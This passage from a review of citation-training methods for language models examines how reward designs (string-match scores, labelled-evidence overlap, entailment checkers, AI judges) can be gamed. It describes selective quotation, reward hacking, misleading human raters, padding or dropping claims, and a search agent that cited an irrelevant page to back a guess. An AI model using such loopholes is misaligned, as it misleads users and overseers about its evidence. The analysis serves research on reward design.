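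These failures aren't selective quotation, however, because the raters had what they needed to reject both answers. The Red Bull passage includes the word "slogan", and the title *Fahrenheit 451* stood above the other quotation. The TruthfulQA result is strong evidence that a quotation can support a false answer, but not that training taught the model to hide anything.

WebGPT did better on the same questions, with 75% of its answers truthful and 54% both truthful and informative. It beat GPT-3 on both measures, although the team scored GPT-3 with an automatic metric and WebGPT with human raters. Nakano and colleagues credit the search engine's filtering and their instructions to prefer reliable sources. GopherCite used whatever pages Google returned, but the two teams tested their systems differently, so we can't attribute the gap in scores to source quality alone. WebGPT also sometimes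 relied on bad sources, and one of its answers was that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

### The incentive to cherry-pick

Nakano and colleagues warned that their own procedure encourages models to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing, even if these don't reflect a fair assessment of the evidence. They expected this to get worse with more capable models and more contested questions. In its announcement of WebGPT, OpenAI concluded that citations will eventually not be enough to judge whether an answer is accurate.

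The team thought it already saw early signs of this, because WebGPT tended to accept the assumptions built into a question. To test this, the team wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each of ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions. One affirming question was "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" Affirming questions seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often. But the models rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and the wording of the question had no clear effect on whether they rejected or endorsed them.

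The test had only 60 questions, so the team drew no firm conclusions. It also covered only the answers. Detecting cherry-picking would have required comparing the passages WebGPT quoted with those it had seen and left out.

The warning is based on the design of the reward, which depends only on the question, the answer and the quoted passages. Suppose two versions of the Harwick report contain the sentence about passenger numbers rising by 30 per cent, but only one goes on to say that the figure is wrong. A GopherCite response that quotes only that sentence gets the same reward in both cases. If the model also quoted the correction, the rater would see that the claim is wrong. The preference for shorter evidence further encourages the model to end the quotation before the correction.

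A sceptical rater could in theory make up for this, as Milgrom's buyer does. But the raters didn't know what else the page contained, and the GopherCite instructions told them to be suspicious of the answer and trust the quotation. Menick and colleagues give an example in which even an expert would find it hard to be sceptical: a model cites a genuine study, and the reader doesn't know that several other teams have failed to replicate it.

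The systems had a clear incentive to quote selectively, but neither paper measures how often they did. Later experiments have tested more directly whether training models on human approval makes raters easier to fool. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), human evaluators made more errors when judging a model's answers after such training than before it.

Both teams proposed debate as a remedy. Nakano and colleagues suggested training models to find evidence both for and against a claim. Menick and colleagues suggested using a second model to find quotations that show when the first model's quotation is misleading. In the interview with Filan, Irving said that a single quotation was never meant to be enough, and that the plan was to move on to several quotations and let an opponent answer with others.

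An opponent could also help with claims that no short passage can prove. To support "No US President was ever an AI researcher", a model would have to quote the occupations of every president. In a debate, it could make the claim without quoting evidence, and the judge could accept it if the opponent failed to name an exception. This wouldn't work for a claim such as "less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word 'foam'", because a few counterexamples can't refute it. Menick and colleagues say that statistical claims need stronger protocols.

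Neither paper tested debate. Many later projects kept the training on evidence but dropped the human raters, who are slow and expensive. For example, *SEEDS* (2026) describes a search agent that is rewarded automatically for matching the known answer to a question and for opening documents that contain that answer.

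## Training rewards for matching a source or labelled evidence

The cheapest replacement for a human rater is a program that compares two texts without judging their meaning. What a model learns from such a reward depends on which text the program compares its answer with. Some projects use the source text, which shows whether a quoted passage is real. Others use a list of passages that people have marked as the right evidence, which can also show what the answer left out.

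### Quoting Wikipedia from memory

Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable by Design*, introduced Quote-Tuning, which trains models to quote Wikipedia without showing them any pages. The models have to reproduce text they memorised during their original training, whereas GopherCite's constrained sampling copied from pages the system had just retrieved.

To reward this, the team needed a fast way to check whether text occurs anywhere in Wikipedia. They used a Bloom filter, a long row of bits. To store a string, the program uses it to compute several positions in the row and switches on the bits there. To test a string, the program computes its positions in the same way and checks those bits. If any bit is off, the string isn't in the filter. If all are on, it almost certainly is, although other strings may have switched on the same bits by chance.

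The program cuts an answer into all its overlapping strings of 25 characters and computes a score called QUIP:

QUIP = (25-character strings in the answer that occur in Wikipedia) / (all 25-character strings in the answer)

The model wrote 32 answers to each of 20,000 questions from Natural Questions. For each question, the program picked two answers whose QUIP scores differed by more than 10 percentage points and whose lengths differed by less than 10%. The team always preferred the answer with the higher score, without checking whether it was correct. They then used direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other.

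The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| QUIP, Natural Questions | 34.9% | 54.5% |
| QUIP, ELI5 (not used in training) | 26.8% | 41.4% |
| Perplexity, Natural Questions (lower means more fluent) | 4.96 | 3.78 |
| TruthfulQA: truthful | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| TruthfulQA: informative | 92.0% | 89.5% |
| TruthfulQA: truthful and informative | 46.6% | 51.5% |

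Training also increased quoting by 10 to 15 points in three other small models. The Llama 2 model lost less than two points on each of four tests of general ability. Its fluency gain may be partly an artefact of using perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Wikipedia's phrasing is very familiar to such models, so quoting it lowers perplexity.

The gain in truthfulness is more interesting because GopherCite had done worse than its base model on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to Wikipedia's reliability. The trained model also became more cautious. When asked whether rats are good at cooking, it replied that it had no information, which counts as truthful but not informative. Caution can't explain the whole gain, because the share of answers that were both truthful and informative also rose. But the team didn't train a comparison model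 to quote an unreliable corpus, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the choice of source.

### What a string match lets through

QUIP measures how much of an answer's text appears in Wikipedia, but the answer doesn't have to name an article or put anything in quotation marks. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how many countries Cadbury sells its chocolate in. The trained model answers "over 50", which is close to Wikipedia's figure for how many countries the company operates in, and the answer has a QUIP score of 73.8%. But the answer credits the number to the company's website, which the model had never visited.

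Common phrases also earn credit. "One of the most important" is exactly 25 characters long, so it counts if it occurs anywhere in Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not distinguish many short quotations from a few long ones, although long ones would be better.

A model can also raise its score by adding background to a claim. Asked for the maximum data rate of the wifi standard 802.11a, the untrained model gave the right figure in one sentence and scored 7.1%. The trained model gave the same figure, added which family of standards 802.11a belongs to and when it appeared, and scored 32.3%. This is a single example, and answers did not get longer on average. When the team removed the rule that paired answers must have similar lengths, answers became about 10% shorter, so the model did not drift towards copying ever longer passages. This makes sense because QUIP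 is a share, so length alone doesn't raise it.

The formula leaves two more serious loopholes that the team didn't test. One is small changes that reverse the meaning. Changing "rose" to "fell" in a copied 300-character passage affects only 28 of the 276 strings, so the passage still scores about 90%. The other is selective quotation, because QUIP, like GopherCite's reward, doesn't depend on the parts of the source that an answer leaves out.

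Adjali, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *EAGER*, used a stricter match, in which a whole extracted phrase has to occur in the input. Their task is event extraction. Given a text, the model lists each event's trigger, such as the word "arrested", and its arguments, such as who made the arrest and where. The groundedness reward is

R = ½ × (share of triggers found word for word in the text + share of arguments found word for word in the text)

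and each share is zero if the model lists nothing of that kind.

On its own, this formula would give full marks to a model that listed the word "the" as every trigger and argument, or copied out the entire text each time. Adjali and colleagues therefore combined it with a reward that measures accuracy against human-labelled events and others that penalise surplus or overlong phrases. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on seven datasets with a form of reinforcement learning that compares several outputs for the same input.

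With rewards for accuracy and valid format only, the average F1 score was 27.36. Adding the groundedness reward raised it to 28.73, although the score fell on three of the seven datasets. With all six rewards, the average was 30.79.

Every version with an additional reward produced between 152 and 196 fewer invented phrases than the baseline. But with the groundedness reward, the model missed 2,422 more arguments than the baseline, the largest increase for any of the rewards. Adjali and colleagues call this over-conservative extraction. It probably happens because each phrase the model lists may fail the match and lower the share that match, while leaving a phrase out carries no penalty as long as the model lists something. A reward for real text can therefore make a model omit more, although this was not selective quotation, because the model had no conclusion to defend.

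The team had added a coverage reward to prevent this, but that reward only compares the number of events and arguments the model lists with the number in the labelled answer, so by its formula any phrases would count. Only the accuracy reward and, in part, the one for overlong phrases depend on whether the model listed the right events and arguments.

### Comparing an answer's evidence with a labelled list

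A program can penalise omissions only if it has a record of what the answer should have contained. Some automatic fact-checking datasets provide this, because annotators marked the passages needed to judge each claim.

He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, trained two models of about 3 billion parameters on such data. The model receives a claim, may search a fixed collection of texts up to three times, and then gives a verdict (support, refute or not enough information) with a list of the passages it relies on. The evidence reward is the intersection of the two sets of passages divided by their union:

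R_evidence = |cited ∩ labelled| / |cited ∪ labelled|

It reaches 1 only if the model cites every labelled passage and nothing else.

A correct verdict earns up to 2 more points, depending on the evidence. For a correct "support" or "refute", the model gets 2 points if it cites all the labelled passages, 1 point if it cites more than half but not all, and none otherwise. A correct "not enough information" earns 2 points without any evidence. Valid formatting adds 1 point.

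Suppose the claim is that Harwick's tram line got more people onto public transport. The right verdict is "refute", and annotators have labelled both the sentence with the 30 per cent rise and the correction as evidence.

| Verdict | Passages cited | Verdict points | Evidence points | Total with format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | The 30 per cent sentence | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Refute | The correction | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
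| Refute | Both | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Refute | Both, plus seven irrelevant passages | 2 | 0.22 | 3.22 |

The selective answer in the top row, which would have passed every check based on the source alone, now loses most of the reward. Oddly, though, a model that reaches the right verdict from the decisive passage alone gets no more than the selective answer, because one passage out of two is not more than half. The formula also penalises padding much less than omission, since a model that cites all nine passages it can retrieve in three searches loses less than a point.

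Training improved both evidence and verdicts. For the model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the share of claims with both the right verdict and the right evidence rose from 19.0% to 49.1% on FEVER, a standard fact-checking dataset that the team hadn't used for training. Verdict accuracy rose on all five test sets, by between 1.4 and 18.4 percentage points. The smallest gain was on HOVER, where checking a claim requires combining information from several Wikipedia articles. The average evidence score there rose from 0.50 to 0.66, but verdict accuracy rose only from 62.3% to 63.7%, so better evidence doesn't guarantee better answers, even when annotators have specified the evidence.

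He and colleagues also tested the effect of removing parts of the reward. Without the evidence reward, the Qwen model's evidence score rose for about 40 training steps and then declined. Without the rule that ties verdict points to evidence, the share of answers that included all the labelled passages fell sharply after about 60 steps. The team concludes that the model had found a shortcut to the right verdict. These tests show that the model stops collecting complete evidence unless the reward requires it. Because the team reported only measures that include the evidence, it is unclear from these tests whether complete evidence made the verdicts more accurate.

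The exemption for "not enough information" could be another loophole, since only that verdict earns full points without evidence. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the Qwen model's combined score for verdict and evidence rose from 63.7% to 90.3% on claims with this label, but only from 2.1% to 11.4% on supported claims. The evaluation also relaxed its evidence requirement for "not enough information". He and colleagues attribute such gains to more cautious, evidence-driven predictions. But the formula would also favour this verdict whenever the model is unlikely to find all the evidence, an explanation the team didn't test.

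### Right answers with the wrong evidence

In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for extracting the right evidence and for recognising when there is none. Given a question and several retrieved passages, the model must either copy out the key sentences and answer, or declare that the passages are insufficient. To create examples with insufficient passages, the team replaced the labelled evidence in half of the training examples with passages that don't answer the question.

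The reward builds up in stages:

- 0 if the format is invalid
- 0.5 if the format is valid but the model wrongly answers or wrongly abstains
- 1.5 if it correctly abstains
- 1.5 + α × (evidence overlap) + β × (answer overlap) if it correctly decides to answer

The weights α and β set how much each part counts. ROUGE-L measures the overlap by finding the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of each text and combines the two fractions into an F1 score.

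On QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers, training raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate of correct abstention from 42.2% to 74.9%. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 78.8% to 74.3%, but its overall accuracy rose slightly. An earlier system, ARENA, used a reward that made no allowance for missing evidence. Its 8-billion-parameter version didn't abstain on any of the 204 questions from HotpotQA, a set based on Wikipedia, for which the retrieved passages were insufficient. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking.

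Their most revealing test replaced ROUGE-L with a reward for exact matches only. Models rarely reproduce a labelled passage perfectly, so they would seldom have received the evidence part of this reward. On HotpotQA, the average overlap with the labelled evidence was 21.8%, compared with 70.4% under the original reward. Yet an AI judge rated 92.6% of the answers to answerable questions as correct, slightly more than the 91.6% under the original reward. Across the six training versions the team compared, evidence overlap ranged from 22% to 70%, while the share of answers judged correct stayed between 89% and 93%.

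The team trained each version only once, so small differences could be due to chance, but the fall in overlap is far too large to dismiss that way. On these questions, a model could learn to answer correctly without learning to show the right evidence. It may have already known the answers, or used the passages without copying the right sentences. Rewarding the evidence made the answers easier to check but not noticeably more accurate.

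ROUGE-L has other weaknesses as a reward that Zhao and colleagues didn't examine. It compares the extracted text with the labelled evidence but doesn't check that the text occurs in the retrieved passages, so a misquotation can score well. If the labelled sentence is "passenger numbers fell by 4 per cent" and the model replaces "fell" with "rose", six of the seven words still match and the overlap is 86%. When a question has several reference texts, only the best match counts, so the reward penalises omission only if each reference contains all the evidence needed.

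### Recovering the paper an author cited

Published research contains many labels for training, because authors have already chosen a source for many of their statements. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) hid a citation in a passage from a computer science paper and trained a model to find the missing source. The model may take up to five actions, such as searching the academic index Semantic Scholar or reading a paper. The last action must be to select a paper from its search results, so it can't invent a reference. The reward is 1 if it picks the paper the author cited and 0 otherwise.

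After training on only 350 passages, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model found the cited paper for 59.8% of test passages from a later year, up from 49.4% before training. Most of the gain came from better searching. The cited paper appeared in the search results for 68.1% of passages, up from 58.6%, and when it appeared, the model picked it 87.7% of the time, up from 84.2%. Accuracy also rose by 11 points on biomedical papers, which the team hadn't used for training.

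Choi and colleagues also tried adding a bonus of 0.1 whenever the cited paper appeared in the search results, even if the model picked another one. With 350 training passages, this version reached only 52.0%. With 1,000 passages, the rewards with and without the bonus performed about equally well, so it is unclear whether the bonus is harmful in general.

This reward measures whether the model cites the same paper as the author, not whether that paper supports the claim. Choi and colleagues examined 100 of the test passages and found that the cited paper directly supported the statement in 68. In 20 it only gave background, and in 15 another paper could plausibly have been cited instead. A model that picks such an alternative gets no reward, even if the alternative is better evidence. Choi and colleagues accept this and describe agreement as a proxy that a separate test of support should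 follow. Because the reward is for matching authors' citations, the model will also learn any tendency authors have to cite studies that agree with them.

### Why good labels are rare

A citation records one source that an author chose to mention, so labels used to penalise selective quotation must also include the passages that count against a conclusion. Annotators can find these passages in a single report, but nobody can list them all for a contested question on the open web. Zhao and colleagues name their dependence on labelled evidence as a main limitation, because it kept them from testing on many other datasets.

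Existing labels also contain mistakes. In one example from He and colleagues, the claim is that the actress Jennifer Garner grew up in a city where two particular rivers meet. The labelled evidence describes her career and the city's location but does not connect her to the city. A model that cited a passage making that connection would lose reward because the passage is unlabelled.

To remove such cases, the team gave each claim and its evidence to OpenAI's GPT-4o and kept only the roughly 70% of examples where it reproduced both the verdict and the evidence labels exactly. But this filter would also have discarded correctly labelled examples that were too hard for GPT-4o, and those may include the claims whose evidence is easiest to misread. Where no labels exist, developers have used entailment models or AI judges to decide whether a passage supports a claim.

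## Training rewards for citations that support the claim

An entailment model or an AI judge can check citations on any subject, so developers who use one as a reward don't need annotators to mark the right evidence first. But these checkers make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit during training. Even if the checker makes no mistakes, the model can raise its score by making only the claims that are easiest to cite.

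### One reward per sentence and per citation

Huang and colleagues turned ALCE's citation recall and citation precision into training rewards. They used Llama 2 7B and about 3,000 questions from ALCE's three datasets, with five retrieved passages for each question. The model hardly cited anything at first, so they began by teaching it to imitate cited answers that ChatGPT had written. After that, each answer gained or lost points in three ways:

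- Correctness: +0.2 for each item on a list of key facts that the answer contains, −0.2 for each item it lacks
- Citation recall: +0.2 for each sentence that its cited passages entail, −0.2 for every other sentence
- Citation precision: +0.2 for each citation that helps to support its sentence, −0.2 for every other citation

The model receives the correctness points at the end of the answer, the recall points at the end of the sentence they concern, and the precision points at the closing bracket of the citation. This placement lets the training algorithm link the points to the part of the answer that earned them. For comparison, the team also trained a version that received the sum of these points as a single score for the whole answer.

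Both versions first went through rejection sampling, in which the model wrote several candidates and learned from the one with the highest score. They then went through reinforcement learning. The table shows the results on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, and on ELI5.

| Measure (%) | After imitating ChatGPT | Single score | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA: expected answers included | 35.6 | 37.3 | 40.1 |
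| ASQA: citation recall | 74.8 | 74.9 | 77.8 |
| ASQA: citation precision | 68.0 | 69.4 | 76.3 |
| ELI5: key claims included | 12.0 | 11.2 | 11.5 |
| ELI5: citation recall | 49.7 | 55.6 | 60.9 |
| ELI5: citation precision | 45.7 | 50.6 | 60.2 |

On the third dataset, QAMPARI, where answers are lists of names, the separate rewards beat the single score by about 1.6 to 3.9 points on every measure.

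Much of this advantage may come from the search method. During rejection sampling, the version with separate rewards picked the best candidates after every sentence, while the other version could only compare finished answers. With reinforcement learning alone, separate rewards raised citation precision by about 2 points on ASQA and ELI5 and barely changed recall.

The ELI5 rows also show that citations can improve a lot without the answers covering more. The team also tested training with some of the rewards removed. With only the citation rewards, the share of expected answers that the model gave on QAMPARI fell from 17.5% to 12.6%. With only the correctness reward, answers got longer, and citation recall on ASQA fell from 77.7% to 49.5%.

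### Fewer claims, better supported

The point system makes it easy to work out when a further sentence pays off. Suppose a sentence has one citation, and the entailment model will accept it with probability p. If it does, the sentence gains 0.2 for recall and 0.2 for precision, and if it doesn't, the sentence loses both. The expected gain is

0.4p − 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4(2p − 1)

which is positive only if p is above one half. A model should therefore add any sentence it can probably support, however trivial, and leave out any sentence it probably can't, however important. The correctness reward counteracts this only for facts on the list.

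The results on ExpertQA, a set of expert-written questions that the team hadn't used for training, fit one half of this prediction. The share of fully supported sentences rose from 51.3% to 66.1%, while the total number of sentences in 2,169 answers fell from 7,293 to 6,256. These figures imply about 1,400 fewer sentences without full support and only about 400 more with it, so the model improved its score mostly by saying less. It didn't pad its answers with trivial sentences, at least not enough to make them longer.

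The share of factual claims was already high and rose only from 83.5% to 83.8%. The training made answers easier to check but not noticeably more accurate.

Most of the citation scores have another weakness because the same entailment model supplied both the reward and the ALCE results. If the model in training had learned to exploit the entailment model's mistakes, the scores would also have risen. Huang and colleagues also inspected 30 answers themselves. About 63% of the citation errors they found were misreadings of the cited passages, and 32% were citations of irrelevant passages. But they were looking for citations that failed, so they could have missed selective citations, which can be accurate.

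### Removing the cited text

An entailment model can't show whether a passage had anything to do with how the answer came about, a problem that Irving acknowledged for GopherCite. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, addressed this by using the answering model as its own checker. The model reads a long document divided into numbered sentences, and after each statement it cites the numbers of the sentences it relies on. A program then hides parts of the document and computes how likely the model would be to write the same statement:

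reward = ln P(statement | only the cited sentences) − ln P(statement | everything except the cited sentences)

The reward is high if the cited sentences are enough to produce the statement and the rest of the document isn't.

Suppose a report gives the cost of Harwick's tram line in one sentence. If the model would generate that cost with probability 0.4 given only that sentence and 0.05 given only the rest of the report, citing the sentence earns a reward of ln(0.4 / 0.05), or about 2.1. If another sentence repeats the cost, the rest of the report supports it equally well, so citing only one of the two earns about zero. The model has to cite both sentences to earn about 2.1, and the strict precision rule in Think&Cite would penalise it for doing so.

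A model could exploit the formula by citing the entire document, which would score very well because no text would be left to produce the statement from. Chuang and colleagues therefore threw out any candidate that cited more than 384 tokens, unless the citation was a single long sentence.

They used the reward to choose the best of ten candidate citations for each statement. They also used it to train the model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, on 2,000 documents to prefer these improved citations to its original ones. Since the improved citations tended to be slightly longer, the model might have learned simply to cite more. To prevent this, the team added random nearby sentences to the original citations whenever those were shorter.

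On a benchmark of long documents, with GPT-4o as the judge, training raised the average citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.9. Choosing the best of ten citations after training raised it to 79.1. Padding the originals didn't fully prevent longer citations, and the average length grew from 83.5 to 105.7 tokens after training. But citation precision also rose on all five datasets, so most of the added text seems to have been relevant.

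SelfCite does not train the model to make fewer or easier claims, because the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair contain the same statements and differ only in their citations. For the same reason, it cannot correct a false statement. If a sentence in the document has misled the model, citing that sentence earns a high reward.

The formula discourages citing evidence against a claim. Suppose the model would write that Harwick's passenger numbers rose by 30 per cent with probability 0.5 from the misleading sentence alone, and 0.01 from the rest of the report, which includes the correction. Citing the misleading sentence earns ln 50, or 3.9. If the model also cites the correction, the first probability falls to, say, 0.2, and the second rises to 0.02 because the remaining text no longer contradicts the claim. The reward drops to ln 10, or 2.3. These probabilities are invented,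 so this is a prediction from the formula, not an observed failure.

### An AI judge for research reports

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to search the web and write long reports with citations. The main reward came from an AI judge, which compared each report with a list of criteria (a rubric) written for that question. A smaller reward depended on the citations.

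To compute it, a language model splits the report into claims. For each claim with citations, the judge decides whether the sources support it fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0), and whether they are relevant (1) or not (0). The claim's score is the F1 of these two numbers. For a claim without citations, the judge decides whether it needs any. If it doesn't, the claim gets full marks, and otherwise it gets zero. The citation reward is

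0.6 × (average score of the claims) + 0.4 × (share of cited sources that exist among the search results)

For example, a report might make four cited claims. The sources fully support two of them and partly support a third, while the fourth has a relevant source that doesn't support it. The scores are 1, 1, 0.67 and 0, which average 0.67. If all the sources exist, the reward is 0.8. Adding four uncited statements of common knowledge would raise it to 0.9, and deleting the two claims without full support would raise it to 1, though neither change would give the reader new information.

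The formula has other weaknesses. A report can still earn 0.4 if its citations all exist but support nothing. Because the judge reads all the sources for a claim as one text, adding an irrelevant citation to a good one may not lower the reward. The rubric reward counteracts some of these weaknesses by requiring specific content.

Shao and colleagues describe another trick: copying search results word for word to maximise citation precision. To counter such tricks, they update the rubrics during training. GPT-4.1 compares several reports on the same question and writes new criteria, including negative ones for bad habits in the reports. In a test with a single question, this reduced the number of answers that contained pointless Python code. The paper gives copying as an example of what negative criteria can suppress, but doesn't report how often it happened.

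On a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, reinforcement learning raised citation precision from 65.3% to 90.5% and recall from 51.6% to 71.6%. The citation reward was active only for the first 650 training steps. To test whether keeping it longer would have helped, the team continued training from step 650 to step 1,300 with and without it. The average score on four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. Both runs had used the reward before step 650, so the test can't show whether the model needed it to learn to cite well.

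The team also found that the version with the highest training reward, which had skipped the initial stage of imitating GPT-5, did much worse on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to score well with the particular judge used in training, but they name other possible causes too, such as differences between the training and benchmark rubrics.

### Checking every part of a question

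A model can't drop the difficult claims if the question determines which claims it has to support. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, used this idea to train search agents, models that answer a question by searching the web over many steps. Developers usually train such agents on puzzle-like questions with one short answer. The reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it isn't, so an agent can get the full reward for a lucky guess.

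Their method, Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR), starts by having a language model split the question into simple statements with placeholders for the unknown names. Suppose the question is: "A novelist who wrote about lighthouse keepers was born in a town that opened a tram line in 2011. When was the company that built its trams founded?" The statements would be:

1. [Novelist] wrote about lighthouse keepers.
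2. [Novelist] was born in [town].
3. [Town] opened a tram line in 2011.
4. [Company] built the trams for [town].
5. [Company] was founded in [year].

A statement counts if it passes three tests. The agent's final response has to name everything the placeholders stand for, the pages it cites have to support the completed statement, and the statement has to be connected to the final answer through other supported statements. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judges the first two tests, and a simple program checks the third. The rubric score is the share of statements that count.

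The agent makes eight attempts at each question, and each attempt receives

R = (1 − α) × outcome + α × outcome × (rubric score / highest rubric score among the eight attempts)

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is 0.3. The table shows four possible attempts at the question about the tram company, assuming that none of the others has a higher rubric score.

| Attempt | Answer | Statements supported | Statements connected | Rubric score | Reward |
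|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports everything but statement 1 | Right | 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.00 |
| Supports only statements 4 and 5 | Right | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| The same, plus statement 1 for a novelist born elsewhere | Right | 3 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| Supports statements 1 to 4 but gives the wrong year | Wrong | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third attempt shows why the connectivity test matters. Many novelists have written about lighthouse keepers, so it is easy to find a page confirming that one of them did. But if the novelist wasn't born in Harwick, nothing links statement 1 to the answer, so that statement doesn't count. Without the test, this attempt would have earned 0.925.

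The other safeguard is a limit of 20 cited web addresses per response. The judge reads the text from all cited pages together and doesn't check which page belongs to which statement. An irrelevant page therefore isn't penalized, and any additional page might support a statement. The limit only reduces this advantage, since an agent with four useful sources could still add sixteen useless ones. The trained agent didn't do this in practice, citing 4.3 pages on average in a sample of questions that all the agents had solved.

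### Better evidence and more right answers

Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, and compared CaRR with training on the outcome alone. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four sets of difficult search questions. The agents could use up to 128,000 tokens of text, twice the limit in training.

| Model and training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
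|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before reinforcement learning | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| 4B, outcome only | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 4B, CaRR | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| 30B, before reinforcement learning | 20.5 | 24.7 | 54.3 | 50.8 |
| 30B, outcome only | 18.9 | 26.1 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
| 30B, CaRR | 24.8 | 33.3 | 57.7 | 56.3 |

On average, CaRR beat outcome-only training by 8.0 points for the smaller model and 6.0 points for the larger one. With the 64,000 tokens used in training, the gaps were 5.1 and 2.6 points. Outcome-only training helped both models at that length, but at 128,000 tokens they scored slightly lower on average than before it.

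This seems to be because outcome-only training taught the agents to take shortcuts. They made fewer searches as training went on, while agents trained with CaRR made more. In the sample of solved questions, the larger agent met all three tests for 4.5 of the roughly ten statements per question before reinforcement learning, 4.0 after outcome-only training and 5.2 with CaRR.

In one example of a shortcut from the paper, the outcome-only agent had to find the nationality of a journalist whom a certain spy had helped to research a novel. After 37 rounds, it gave up on finding the spy. It picked David Ignatius, a well-known American journalist who writes spy novels, cited a real encyclopedia page that confirms his nationality, and answered "American". But Ignatius has nothing to do with the question, and the right answer was "Australian".

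The agent trained with CaRR took 54 rounds and answered correctly, but its reasoning shows how a checklist can lead an agent to stretch its evidence. According to the question, another spy had accidentally blown his cover to a group of foreign officers. The agent noticed that its source mentioned a former acquaintance instead of a spy, but decided to cite it as a match anyway. Zhang and colleagues present this question as fully solved.

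The team also trained the smaller model without the connectivity test, and accuracy fell by between 2.4 and 6.3 points. They attribute the drop to agents collecting facts unrelated to the answer. In a separate test with the same model, they added the rubric score to every attempt, including those with wrong answers. Accuracy fell to between 13.3% and 40.8% on the four benchmarks, lower on each than before reinforcement learning. Well-cited wrong answers had sometimes received a higher reward than the average attempt, so the model learned to produce them.

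The judge agreed with human verdicts on 95.1% of 164 statements, but the responses in that check came from the model before reinforcement learning. A model trained against the judge for a long time may produce more of the cases the judge gets wrong.

CaRR is strong evidence that rewarding supported claims can lead to more correct answers. Its questions come with a complete list of conditions the correct answer must meet, which helps because each condition an agent checks may rule out a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not transfer directly to training on open-ended questions, where some requirements go unstated. For example, someone who asks whether a tram line was a success doesn't list the statistics an honest answer would have to mention.

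### Support for right and wrong answers

Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, used a reward for entailment in two fields where mistakes are costly. One task was to diagnose heart conditions from hospital records, and the other was to answer multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam. The model writes down its reasoning before its answer. An entailment model then compares the reasoning with each part of the evidence separately, such as the physical examination or a retrieved document, and subtracts the probability that the evidence contradicts it from the probability that the evidence entails it. The result furthest from zero becomes the grounding score g, and the total reward is

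R = format + correctness + 2 × (g + 1)/2

where format is 1 if the response has the required structure and 0 if it doesn't, and correctness is between 0 and 1.

Using only the most extreme result could encourage selective use of evidence. If one section of the record scores +0.95 and two others score −0.90, then g is 0.95, even though the average is negative. The medical results show no sign of such selective use. For Llama 3.2 3B, the average score over all sections rose from 0.45 to 0.77, nearly as high as the average of the most extreme scores.

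This model's F1 score for its top three diagnoses rose from 37.0 to 54.5. The gain came from the correctness reward, since the score reached 57.5 without the grounding reward. In all three models compared with and without the grounding reward, adding it increased support but lowered F1 by 2.9 to 4.9 points.

The team also trained the models differently, on pairs of responses in which the preferred one had better support, whether or not it was right. Readers can calculate from the published figures how many diagnoses had support and how many of those were right.

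| Model | Before training | Trained for support only | Trained for support and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% supported, 48% of those right | 77% supported, 49% right | 86% supported, 72% right |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% supported, 54% right | 73% supported, 54% right | 74% supported, 74% right |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59% supported, 60% right | 81% supported, 59% right | 72% supported, 59% right |
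| Gemma 3 12B | 52% supported, 60% right | 62% supported, 59% right | 62% supported, 61% right |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% supported, 63% right | 77% supported, 63% right | 68% supported, 66% right |

Training for support alone gave every model many more supported diagnoses, but a supported diagnosis was no more likely to be right than before. The models had learned to support right and wrong answers about equally well. When the reward also included correctness, supported diagnoses became much more likely to be right only for the two Llama models. The comparison is imperfect because the preferred responses in the support-only training often came from other models. Some diagnoses counted as wrong may also have been reasonable, since the right answers came from the codes recorded for each hospital stay.

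The bar exam results suggest the same thing. After training for support and correctness, Llama 3.1 8B answered 60.7% of the questions correctly, up from 57.3%, a difference well within the margin of error of about 9 points. The share of all answers that were right and supported rose from 18.8% to 41.0%, but the share that were wrong and supported also rose, from 6.8% to 22.2%. Among its wrong answers alone, the share with support rose from 16% to 56%. In the other three models, the share of all answers that were wrong but supported also rose, by 2.6 to 6 points.

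A wrong answer can get a high grounding score if its reasoning restates genuine facts from the evidence but draws the wrong conclusion, or if the entailment model makes a mistake. To test for entailment mistakes, Tamo and colleagues rescored the medical responses with an entailment model that was not used in training. The share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported still rose for all five models, but by 1 to 16 points, compared with 5 to 30 points under the original entailment model. The team suspects that the second entailment model was worse at medical language. Part of the original gain may also have come from the trained models learning to write in ways that the first entailment model happened to score highly.

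### Training against a judge with a known bias

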